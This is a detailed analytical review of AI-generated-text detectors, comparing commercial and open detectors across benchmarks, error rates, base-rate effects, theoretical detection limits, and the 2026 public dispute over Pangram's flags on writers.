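Both methods separate human from fully generated text equally well, so a standard benchmark would show no difference between them. On edited texts, the RoBERTa version of EditLens is much better at detecting that a model was used at all, while the style measurements are better at telling editing from generation. A school that bans all AI would prefer EditLens, and one that allows editing would prefer the style measurements. Averaging the two scores gave 0.91 for human against edited text and 0.97 for edited against generated text, so the average would serve either school nearly as well as its preferred method.

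Some rules still depend on facts that the final text may not contain. *Humanly* (2026) notes that a detector can't recover the human draft behind an AI translation, or show that a person's carefully edited text began as an AI draft. It proposes recording the writing process instead, which helps only if the writer agrees beforehand. For benchmarks, the simplest remedy is to report rewritten human text as a separate group, as ARB does. Readers can then treat the flag rate for that group as a false-positive rate if they permit rewriting, or as a detection rate if they forbid it.

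## Ready-made and commercial detectors compared

Most people who want to check a text use a detector that someone else has trained. Studies of these ready-made detectors often include a "RoBERTa baseline". This may be a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the benchmark's texts, or OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text, used as released.

Shen and colleagues ran the 2019 classifier on the four benchmarks on which they trained their own RoBERTas:

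| Benchmark | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.605 | 11.3% |
| MAGE | 0.725 | 19.7% |
| FAID | 0.459 | 1.1% |
| MIRAGE | 0.511 | 2.9% |

Their own RoBERTa detectors had AUROCs between 0.976 and 1.000 on the same tests. A detector that beats "RoBERTa" on FAID may therefore have beaten a score of 0.459 or 0.997.

Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, the paper that introduced MIRAGE, give results for "RoBERTa-Base" and "RoBERTa-Large". Their results table marks both as training-based methods and cites the paper on the original encoder, so a reader could easily assume that they trained the two on MIRAGE's data. Both are OpenAI's classifier. On texts of 90 to 220 words, its AUROC was close to chance for every task:

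| What the model did | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a new text | 0.552 | 0.472 |
| Polished a human text | 0.486 | 0.517 |
| Rewrote a human text | 0.502 | 0.557 |

The base version's AUROC was 0.250, far below chance, on an older set of biomedical texts that GPT-4o had polished. The classifier is a fair example of how a 2019 detector performs on today's text, but its results are almost no evidence of how good RoBERTa is as an encoder.

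### Three commercial detectors on everyday texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares the 2019 classifier with three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. About half are excerpts from novels, and the rest are news, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length for every passage. Jabarian and Imas work at the University of Chicago and declare no conflict of interest. The university and Google funded them, and Google made one of the generators but none of the detectors.

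For each kind of text, they set each detector's threshold to maximize the gap between its true positive rate and false positive rate. In the table, the first figure is the share of human texts flagged and the second is the share of machine texts missed, averaged over the four generators.

| Text (average length in words) | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 3.3% |
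| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% / 0.8% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 4.0% |
| Blog posts (199) | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 2.4% |
| News (460) | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% |
| Résumés (790) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Novels (967) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 1.0% |

All three detectors do well on long texts, and Pangram is the only one that keeps both error rates below 1% on short reviews. But Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds for these results using the test texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, values a customer could not have known in advance.

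The differences look less one-sided with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the generator. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages but missed fewer machine-written passages than Pangram for three of the four generators. OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those written by Claude Opus 4.

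The novels may also have been too easy to classify. On a standard readability formula, the human excerpts average school grade 45, because some of the old novels contain no full stops, while the machine ones average 8 to 10. Punctuation alone would be enough to identify those human excerpts. All the human passages also come from public collections, so the companies may have trained on some of them.

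Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news texts by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%. There seem to have been only nine such texts per generator, so these percentages would be just four misses and two. One of the published examples of a short machine text is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write the passage, which is easy to recognize as machine-written.

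Jabarian and Imas then put every machine text through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized texts for any combination of generator and kind of text, OriginalityAI missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. The *IdeaLens* team later ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on humanized texts from the same collection. It missed 15% of those under 500 words and 0.1% of the longer ones. Jabarian and Imas may have used the very low thresholds they had tuned for short texts, whereas the later team used Pangram's published one, so the higher miss rate on short texts probably doesn't mean that Pangram got worse.

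### Conflicting figures for the 2019 classifier

At a threshold of 0.5, the 2019 classifier flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human-written passages. With the tuned thresholds, it flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the kind of text. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute uses the 78% figure in its summary, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). In *IdeaLens*, however, the same classifier flagged only 4.4% of the human-written texts in a different dataset at its default threshold.

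A swapped output could produce a gap that large, but different texts hardly could. If Jabarian and Imas read the probability for "human" as the one for "machine", a classifier that really flagged 5% of their human passages would appear to flag 95%. They describe using the machine probability, so this is only a guess, but anyone with their code could check it. The classifier would be a poor detector either way, since its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.78 in their tests and would be between 0.22 and 0.60 with the outputs swapped.

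### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a policy cap, the largest share of human texts it will accept a detector flagging as AI-written. Each detector then gets the threshold that catches the most machine texts without exceeding the cap. With a cap of 1%, the share of machine texts caught is the TPR at 1% FPR.

The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that each detector missed under three caps.

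| Cap on human texts flagged | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

GPTZero goes from missing everything to missing 2.9% because its scores are so coarse. It flagged the same 14 human passages (0.7%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave all 14 the highest possible score. A cap of 0.5% allows only about ten, so meeting it requires a threshold above every score, at which GPTZero catches nothing.

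Jabarian and Imas conclude that Pangram is the only detector to meet a strict cap on the false alarm rate without losing accuracy. GPTZero's exclusion depends on four or five passages. If they had scored lower, GPTZero would have met the 0.5% cap and still missed only 2.9% of the machine texts. The paper also reports results for a 0.01% cap, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it, since a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.05%.

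The method is still a good way to choose a detector if the institution has enough human-written texts of its own to set the threshold. It also makes prices easier to compare. Pangram cost an average of 2.3 cents per passage, OriginalityAI 4.1 cents and GPTZero 5.7 cents.

### Commercial detectors at their default settings

Most customers read a detector's verdict without ever setting a threshold. In July 2026, Epoch AI, an independent research group, tested detectors from the same three companies this way. The test included 495 human passages by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific writing, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8%. No detector missed more than 0.7% of the texts that models wrote from a short prompt, but detection fell sharply when the models imitated a particular author from writing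 samples.

OriginalityAI had made the opposite kind of error a year earlier, when it rarely flagged human text but missed many machine texts. A lower default threshold would explain both changes, though the company may also have retrained the detector. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on a machine text as a miss, a stricter rule than many other studies use.

Commercial detectors also disagree with each other on real text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles labelled human but only 78% of those labelled AI-generated, even with GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. Nobody knows who wrote the 108 articles that Pangram called AI-generated and GPTZero called human, so the overall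 agreement rate of 88% doesn't show whether Pangram wrongly flagged some human-written articles or GPTZero missed a good deal of AI text.

### The IdeaLens comparison

*IdeaLens* (October 2026) contains the broadest recent comparison. It introduces a detector, also called IdeaLens, designed to identify whether a person or a model came up with a document's ideas, regardless of who wrote the words. As a control, its developers also built ProseLens, an ordinary detector that classifies the text itself. They compared the two with 17 existing detectors on 19 outside benchmarks and a few collections of their own.

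The table gives averages over 19 collections of human text, 19 of machine text, 8 of machine text humanized or altered to evade detection, and 12 of human text that a model had polished, rewritten or translated. Some collections belong to more than one group.

| Detector | Threshold | Human text flagged | Machine text caught | Altered machine text caught | AI-edited human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
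| Pangram 4 | its own | 0.3% | 97.3% | 94.9% | 56.2% |
| ProseLens | recalibrated | 0.7% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 49.3% |
| EditLens-3B | recalibrated | 0.2% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 27.9% |
| EditLens, RoBERTa-large | recalibrated | 0.2% | 59.3% | 45.4% | 13.3% |
| MELD | its own | 8.2% | 98.2% | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Desklib | its own | 14.6% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| Binoculars | its own | 1.0% | 40.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% |
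| OpenAI 2019, base | its own | 4.4% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 7.5% |

The different thresholds make it hard to rank these detectors. The team kept the thresholds that developers had published. For ProseLens and EditLens, they set each threshold to flag 1% of 80,000 human web documents. Doing the same for MELD and Desklib would probably have reduced their false alarms, but also reduced the share of machine text they caught by an unknown amount. EditLens-3B ended up flagging only 0.2% of human text, so the team could have lowered its threshold to catch more machine text.

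*IdeaLens* calls EditLens-3B the strongest existing open detector, but MELD has higher balanced accuracy (95.0% against 90.8%). MELD wrongly flags 8% of human texts, so choosing EditLens-3B makes sense for anyone who can't accept that many false alarms. However, MELD might also beat EditLens-3B at a stricter threshold.

A few collections have a large effect on the averages. Pangram 4 caught at least 94% of the machine texts in 17 of the 19 collections but only 75.7% in Sem-Detect, a set of peer reviews, where ProseLens caught all of them. That collection accounts for about four-fifths of ProseLens's lead. Without it, ProseLens would average 98.9% and Pangram 4 would average 98.5%. EditLens-3B caught more than 93% in over half of the collections, but only 21.6% in a set of short stories and 15.4% in a set of texts in 24 languages.

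The comparison is also not independent of Pangram. The company gave the team research credits, and an earlier version of its detector supplied all of ProseLens's training labels. Pangram's labels also determined which web documents counted as human when the team set the thresholds. One *IdeaLens* author also worked on the Pangram 4 report, and another is an author of EditLens. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, and Pangram doesn't rank first on every measure. But ProseLens can't provide an independent check of Pangram's accuracy, because the team trained it to reproduce Pangram's labels.

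### Human text that a model has edited

Pangram 4 flagged more than half of the AI-edited human texts, but the rate varied with the kind of editing. In a collection of student essays, it flagged 54.6% of those with minor corrections by a model and 94.3% of those a model had rewritten with the same content. ProseLens flagged 45.8% and 77.1%, respectively. In a collection of peer reviews, Pangram 4 flagged 61% of those a model had polished but only 0.1% of those a model had translated.

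*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, which makes the result for translations less surprising. A "human" verdict on a translated text is therefore weak evidence that the writer did not use AI.

Pangram 4 flagged 59% of the polished peer reviews collected by Saha and colleagues, whereas the version they tested labelled 25% as AI or mixed. The detector has changed, but the scoring rule may also contribute to the difference. Pangram 4 estimates what shares of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. The *IdeaLens* team followed Pangram's own report and counted a text as AI if the AI-written share plus half the AI-assisted share was at least 0.5. A review rated as entirely AI-assisted scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as AI. A conference that permits polishing would do better to use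 the AI-written share alone.

Length made a difference as well. Pangram flagged 63% of the polished reviews under 500 words and 26% of the longer ones.

EditLens-3B flags fewer edited texts partly because of its threshold. Its score estimates how much a model has changed a text, and the recalibrated threshold was 0.828, so a lightly edited text is classified as human. In a collection of human drafts that a model edited eight times in a row, EditLens-3B flagged at most 3.7% of the texts at any stage. Pangram flagged none of the original drafts and 48.5% of the final versions.

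### How these detectors differ from a fine-tuned BERT

Baidya and colleagues trained their 110-million-parameter BERT detector on about 37,000 texts from HC3. Dedicated detectors are often larger and usually trained on more varied text, and some learn something other than a "human" or "machine" label.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the first public version of Pangram, a transformer classifier like a fine-tuned BERT. Its main novelty is the choice of training texts. Most human texts are easy to recognise, so adding more of them at random teaches a detector little. Emi and Spero instead search large collections of human writing for hard negatives, texts that the current detector wrongly flags as AI-written. A language model then writes a "mirror" of each one, a text on the same topic and of similar length, and they retrain the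 detector on both. Because the two texts match in topic and approximate length, the detector has to use other differences to tell them apart.

According to Pangram's report, this method lowers false-positive rates by "orders of magnitude" on kinds of writing with many human examples, such as reviews. Both authors work for Pangram, and the tests are the company's own.

Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, report a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a false-negative rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts. If a detector catches 99.66% of machine texts while flagging 0.0041% of human ones, its AUROC must be at least

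$$(1-\text{FPR}) \times \text{TPR} = 0.999959 \times 0.996604 \approx 0.9966.$$

The AUROC probably comes from a harder test set, or from a different score than the one used for the verdicts. In the *IdeaLens* comparison, Pangram 4 flagged human texts at about 70 times the rate the company reports and missed machine texts at eight times the reported rate. Both error rates are still low, but customers should expect rates closer to these than to the company's figures.

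EditLens, from Thai and colleagues, instead learns to predict how much a model has changed a human text. For training, its developers measure how similar the original is to the edited version, but the detector sees only the edited version. The developers checked the similarity measures against the judgements of human readers. The larger version of EditLens uses a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the smaller one uses RoBERTa-large. Three of the four EditLens authors also worked on the Pangram 4 report.

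*MELD* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a human or a machine wrote a text, which family of models wrote it, and what kind of rewriting it has been through. The last two labels should discourage the network from treating all machine text as one style. Its developers report that it ranks first among open-source entries on RAID's public leaderboard. In the *IdeaLens* comparison, MELD flagged 8.2% of human texts. The two results are compatible because RAID sets each detector's threshold to reach a fixed false-positive rate, while the *IdeaLens* team used MELD's default threshold.

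Desklib, an open detector from 2025, comes in general and academic versions. In the *IdeaLens* comparison, the academic version caught 95.1% of machine texts but also flagged 38.8% of human ones, so using it at its default threshold would be risky for a university.

### What explains the lead

Size alone doesn't explain why the best of these detectors do so well. ProseLens uses a language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. Its developers also trained ModernBERT-large, which has 0.4 billion parameters, on the same 842,000 web documents with the same labels. On average, the smaller detector caught 99.1% of machine texts and flagged 1.0% of human ones, almost the same as the large one. Its averages leave out one collection of machine texts and one of human texts. If the missing machine texts are the ones in 24 languages, of which the large detector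 caught only 82.5%, the large detector would average 99.8% on the other 18 collections, still less than one point above the smaller one.

The two versions of EditLens suggest that size matters more. The 3-billion-parameter version caught 81.8% of machine texts and the RoBERTa-large version caught 59.3%, at the same false-positive rate. But RoBERTa reads only the first 512 tokens and is a much older network, so the difference may not be due to size.

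Training data seems to matter most for unaltered text. ProseLens, built on ModernBERT-large, caught 99.1% of machine texts, while EditLens, built on the similarly sized RoBERTa-large, caught 59.3%. Part of that 40-point gap comes from ProseLens's longer input and higher false-positive rate, and part from EditLens's focus on editing. ProseLens also benefited because the team set its thresholds on the same kind of web documents used to train it. Still, an encoder that anyone can download came close to the best commercial detector after training on enough documents with good labels. Training the 30-billion-parameter version cost only $710 in computing time, and the Pangram labels came with an existing collection of web documents.

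The role of hard negatives is less clear. Pangram 4 flagged at most 3.3% of the human texts in any of the 19 collections without any threshold adjustment, which is the kind of result that training on hard negatives should produce. ProseLens did nearly as well without its own search for hard negatives, but it was trained on labels that already reflected Pangram's search. Isolating the effect would require comparing two detectors that differ only in whether their training included hard negatives.

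On altered text, the ModernBERT version of ProseLens caught 76.2%, the large version 90.6% and Pangram 4 94.9%. A larger network seems to help, although the team also trained it with a different method. Pangram's lead is greatest on particular attacks. It caught every altered text in MELD's collection, compared with 73% for the large ProseLens, and 94% of those from StealthGPT, compared with 64%. Training on Pangram's labels for ordinary web pages evidently didn't give ProseLens all of Pangram's resistance to attack. The most likely reason is that Pangram trained on altered text, but the published results can't confirm this.

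Commercial developers can also retrain their detectors when new models come out. ProseLens caught fewer stories by two Claude models released after its developers collected its training documents, while Pangram 4's detection rate did not fall.

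## What a test score says about reliability on a single text

The scores reported so far describe a detector's performance on a collection of texts. A teacher or an editor usually has one text and wants to know whether a model wrote it. How far they can trust the detector's result depends on how common machine-written text is among the texts they check, and on how closely the writers of those texts resemble the writers in the test. It also depends on how much human and machine text differ, since that limits every detector.

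### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the AUROC of any detector $D$ satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}(D) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. It is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to produce each possible text, and 1 if they never produce the same text. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities across all possible texts.

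Suppose a question has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability from a human | Probability from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

The TV is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3$, so no detector can have an AUROC above $0.5 + 0.3 - 0.045 = 0.755$. The best possible detector gives C the highest score and A the lowest, and its AUROC is 0.695. Even an ideal detector, therefore, may not reach the bound.

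TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. Flagging only answer C catches 50% of the machine answers and 20% of the human ones, a gap of 30 points, and no other rule gives a larger gap. A detector can therefore catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89. If TV is 0.2, AUROC can't exceed 0.68.

The bound applies to any reader or program that judges from the text alone, but not to a teacher who has also seen the student's drafts. It also holds when the human text comes from a single person and the machine text from a model trained to imitate that person, in which case TV could be much smaller.

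The theorem doesn't give the size of TV for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language with three-token sentences, and larger networks came closer to its true distribution. In the other, they compared GPT-2's output with web text after replacing each token with one of five vocabulary groups. The estimated TV fell from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. But merging tokens hides differences, so this method tends to underestimate TV, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

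Later results don't show the decline they predicted, at least for models writing in their usual style. Nakajima and Mizuno's study included models from 2026, and its detectors trained on the right model version had a median true-positive rate of 99.9%, which implies a TV of about 0.99.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic when someone has several samples from the same source. Their example is a social media account with many posts. For a set of $n$ independent samples, the relevant TV is the distance between whole sets, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows unless human and machine text are identical. With a TV of 0.1 for one sample, AUROC can't exceed about 0.6, but with enough samples it can come close to 1. To reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$, the ideal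 detector needs

$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

samples, where $\delta$ is the TV for one sample. The $\Omega$ means that the required number grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets, so halving $\delta$ makes it about four times as large. *How Short Is Too Short?* derives a similar rule for the length of a single text.

Suppose a certain sentence pattern appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, and a detector simply counts it. If the sentences are independent, the detector performs roughly as follows:

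| Sentences | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

Chakraborty and colleagues found the same tendency with real detectors. On news and Wikipedia passages, the AUROC of OpenAI's 2019 classifier and of ZeroGPT, a public detector, rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with passage length.

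Another of their results seems too high. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two. If its scores follow normal curves with equal spread, adding a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. One possible explanation is that the same passages appeared in both training and test pairs.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also concludes that the pessimistic argument leaves out the length and number of samples. But a teacher often has only one essay, and its sentences are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples and find that detection then requires more samples.

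Extra text from one person can also make a mistake more likely. The theorem treats human samples as draws from human writing in general, but 400 sentences by one person reflect that person's style. If someone uses the pattern above in 55% of her sentences, this detector can't distinguish her writing from a machine's. It would flag a single sentence of hers about 1% of the time, but a sample of 400 about 95% of the time.

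### What high and near-chance scores prove

Rearranging the bound gives the smallest TV that is consistent with a measured AUROC:

$$\text{TV} \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUROC})}$$

An AUROC of 0.99 means that TV is at least 0.86, apart from sampling error. One successful detector is therefore enough to show that two sets of texts are separable. An AUROC of 0.51 means only that TV is at least 0.01, so the texts may be nearly identical, or the detector may be missing an obvious difference.

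Ozaman, for example, tested two versions of Binoculars on the same Kazakh texts. One scored near chance and the other reached an AUROC of 0.931. An AUROC that high requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.63 between human and machine text, so the near-chance score was a failure of the detector. If only the weaker version had existed, someone might have concluded that Kazakh machine text was undetectable.

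A high score is evidence only about the collections of texts in the test, which may differ from each other in length or formatting as well as authorship.

### Base rates

The true-positive rate is the share of machine texts that a detector flags. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs the reverse, the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote. This depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of machine-written texts among all those checked:

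$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table shows what happens when a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 texts.

| Machine-written texts | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 98.1% |
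| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |

When only 1% of the texts are machine-written, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Accuracy is still at its highest, because almost all the texts are human-written and the detector labels 99% of those correctly.

When few texts are machine-written, reducing false positives helps much more than catching more machine texts. If the detector caught all 100 machine texts in the last row, 50% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90 but had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 90% of its flags would be right. The gap between Pangram's own error rates and those in *IdeaLens* therefore matters. With 1% of texts machine-written, 99.6% of Pangram 4's flags would be right at the company's rates, but only 77% at the *IdeaLens* averages.

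Base rates vary widely even on the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected its estimates for detector errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. If the error rates in the table applied to both, 97% of flags would be right on .com sites and 85% on .gov sites. But error rates also vary by type of site. An open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

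A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. With a base rate of 1%, a text flagged by two independent detectors with the error rates above would be AI-written 99% of the time. But detectors often share training data or methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial Pangram 4 out of their main estimates because its errors were too similar to those of the open version.

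### No errors in 10,000 web pages

The best detectors now produce so few false positives that a test may find none. *IdeaLens* used 10,000 web pages from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so that any flag would be an error, and Pangram 4 flagged none.

This doesn't mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent texts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

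$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a detector with no false flags in 10,000 pages, the upper limit on the false flag rate is 0.03%. The IdeaLens detector wrongly flagged one page, so its upper limit is about 0.05%.

The limit applies to the average over pages like these, and the rate for a particular kind of writer could be much higher. Suppose one page in 10,000 is in a style that the detector flags 30% of the time, and it never flags anything else. Its overall rate is 0.003%, so it has about a 74% chance of flagging none of 10,000 pages, but a person who writes in that style has a 30% chance of being flagged on each text.

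The sample also leaves out several kinds of writing, apparently including texts under 500 words, the minimum length for the project's other web documents. Shorter texts can be harder to classify. On the DetectRL-X benchmark, Pangram 4 flagged 4.0% of 5,895 human texts under 500 words as AI-written and none of the 1,274 longer ones. Some of those short texts may be mislabeled, a problem Shill and Nandi found in copies of the similarly named DetectRL.

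Translation can make human text look machine-written. Pangram 4 flagged none of about 1,200 human pages in 24 languages, but it flagged 2.2% of them after Gemini translated them into English. Subject matter may also have this effect. The *IdeaLens* team asked 17 computer science students and faculty members to write 50 stories in person, using outlines of AI-generated stories but writing every sentence themselves. Pangram 4 flagged four of the 50, or 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 19%. The team suspects that character names that models often use, such as "Mara", triggered the flags.

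Age is another limitation, because people who wrote web pages in 2019 had not yet picked up phrases from chatbots. The pages also come from C4, a widely used public collection, so a detector's developers may have trained on some of them. A detector can misclassify unfamiliar human text with high confidence, as Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa did on new topics.

The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but that both had higher false-positive rates when "mixed" labels also counted. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. A limit calculated for "AI" verdicts is therefore a poor guide to the false-positive rate for "mixed" ones.

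### The 2026 dispute over Pangram

These questions became public in the autumn of 2026. In October, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, when a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and according to Visokay and colleagues, there was no conclusive finding when they wrote. In France, an anonymous account on X accused a Haitian-Canadian author of using AI. De Vignemont (2026) argues in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* that a political project lay behind that accusation. Much of the argument that followed was about Pangram and how much its flags prove.

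#### The case for the writers

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes what happened to Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote without AI. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human. NPR doesn't name the detectors.

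NPR also gives an example that is easier to verify. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector labeled one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, which can cause false positives in detectors that rely on predictability. Shane's example is weak evidence about Pangram 4, a much newer detector that works differently.

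The writers' best argument holds even if the average error rate is low. An editor who screens thousands of texts may accept a few mistakes, but a wrongly flagged writer can lose a contract and a reputation, and may have no way to find out what triggered the flag. For example, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. If people had written all of them, a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced 11 false flags a month, and a rate of 0.03% would have produced about one every three months. The Pan-African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* calls for clear rules, transparent evidence, human review and a chance to respond before anyone's reputation suffers.

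A writer's denial and a detector's flag can also both be accurate. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram gave original abstracts scores near zero, but many scores rose sharply after a model refined only the wording. A person who wrote a text and then had a model correct it might reasonably say that AI didn't write it.

#### Bender's objection to accuracy claims

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that people misread "accuracy" claims when they apply them to a single text. Accuracy depends on the mix of human and machine texts in the test, as the base-rate table above shows. She also objects to reporting only one type of error, because a program that labels every text "human" has no false positives and one that labels every text "AI" has no false negatives.

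Bender gives two examples from Pangram's website. In one, Pangram reports that Pangram 4 labelled 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated, but gives no false-positive rate. In the other, it reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays from a public corpus, but gives no false-negative rate. A third page has the headline "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", and Bender points out that the only evidence for it is Pangram's own scores. That reasoning is circular because it assumes the scores are right about the stories whose authorship is in dispute.

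Together, the two results weaken her objection to one-sided reporting. If Pangram 4 used the same threshold in both tests, it can't have labeled every text the same way. But the tests used different kinds of text, so they don't show both error rates for any one kind of writing.

Bender also considers zero errors suspicious, since perfect results often mean that test data leaked into training, which is a real possibility with a public corpus. However, a very good detector would sometimes get this result without any leak. At the company's reported false-positive rate of 0.0041%, 25,996 essays would produce about one false flag on average, with a 34% chance of none. Testing the detector on texts that its developers can't have seen would settle the matter.

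Bender sees evaluation as only part of the issue. She thinks the larger issue is racism, including the use of software to make it look objective and the demand that Black authors keep proving their credibility. Even a detector with equal error rates for every group could do unequal harm if people used it mainly to check Black authors.

#### The case for the detector

In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, the blogger Whitcomb (2026) presents the defenders' main evidence, a test by another blogger, Cremieux. Pangram flagged none of the 150 articles tested that the Pan-African Review had published before 2024. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024 and rose much further in 2025 and 2026. Some critics argue that detectors flag African writers because they learned to write careful, formal English, but in that case Pangram should also have flagged the older articles. Pangram's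 chief executive, Max Spero, said that the company had not trained on the magazine's articles.

This is a good test because it compares articles from the same magazine over time. Formal English alone can't easily explain why the flags appeared only after 2023. But Spero's statement is the only evidence against training data leakage, and 150 articles are too few to show that errors are very rare. The table gives upper limits on the false-positive rate for several tests in which Pangram flagged no human texts, assuming the texts are independent.

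| Human texts | Number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pan-African Review articles | 150 | 2.0% |
| Stories in the *IdeaLens* comparison | 1,345 | 0.22% |
| Web pages from 2019 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Student essays, tested by Pangram | 25,996 | 0.012% |

*IdeaLens* also supports the defenders. Pangram 4 flagged at most one of 3,909 essays by people learning English, so there is little sign of a general bias against them. But learners' essays may be quite different from the polished prose of a professional African writer, so the magazine test is useful despite its size.

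Old articles can also help to estimate how many recent flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate hasn't changed and $q$ is the share of recent articles that the detector flags, then

$$P(\text{human} \mid \text{flag}) \;\leq\; \frac{\text{FPR}}{q}$$

If Pangram's false-positive rate is at most 2% and it flagged 40% of recent articles, at most 5% of those flags could be wrong, but if it flagged only 4%, up to half could be. A large rise in flags at a magazine is therefore good evidence that AI use there has increased, but weaker evidence about any one contributor, whose style may differ from the others'.

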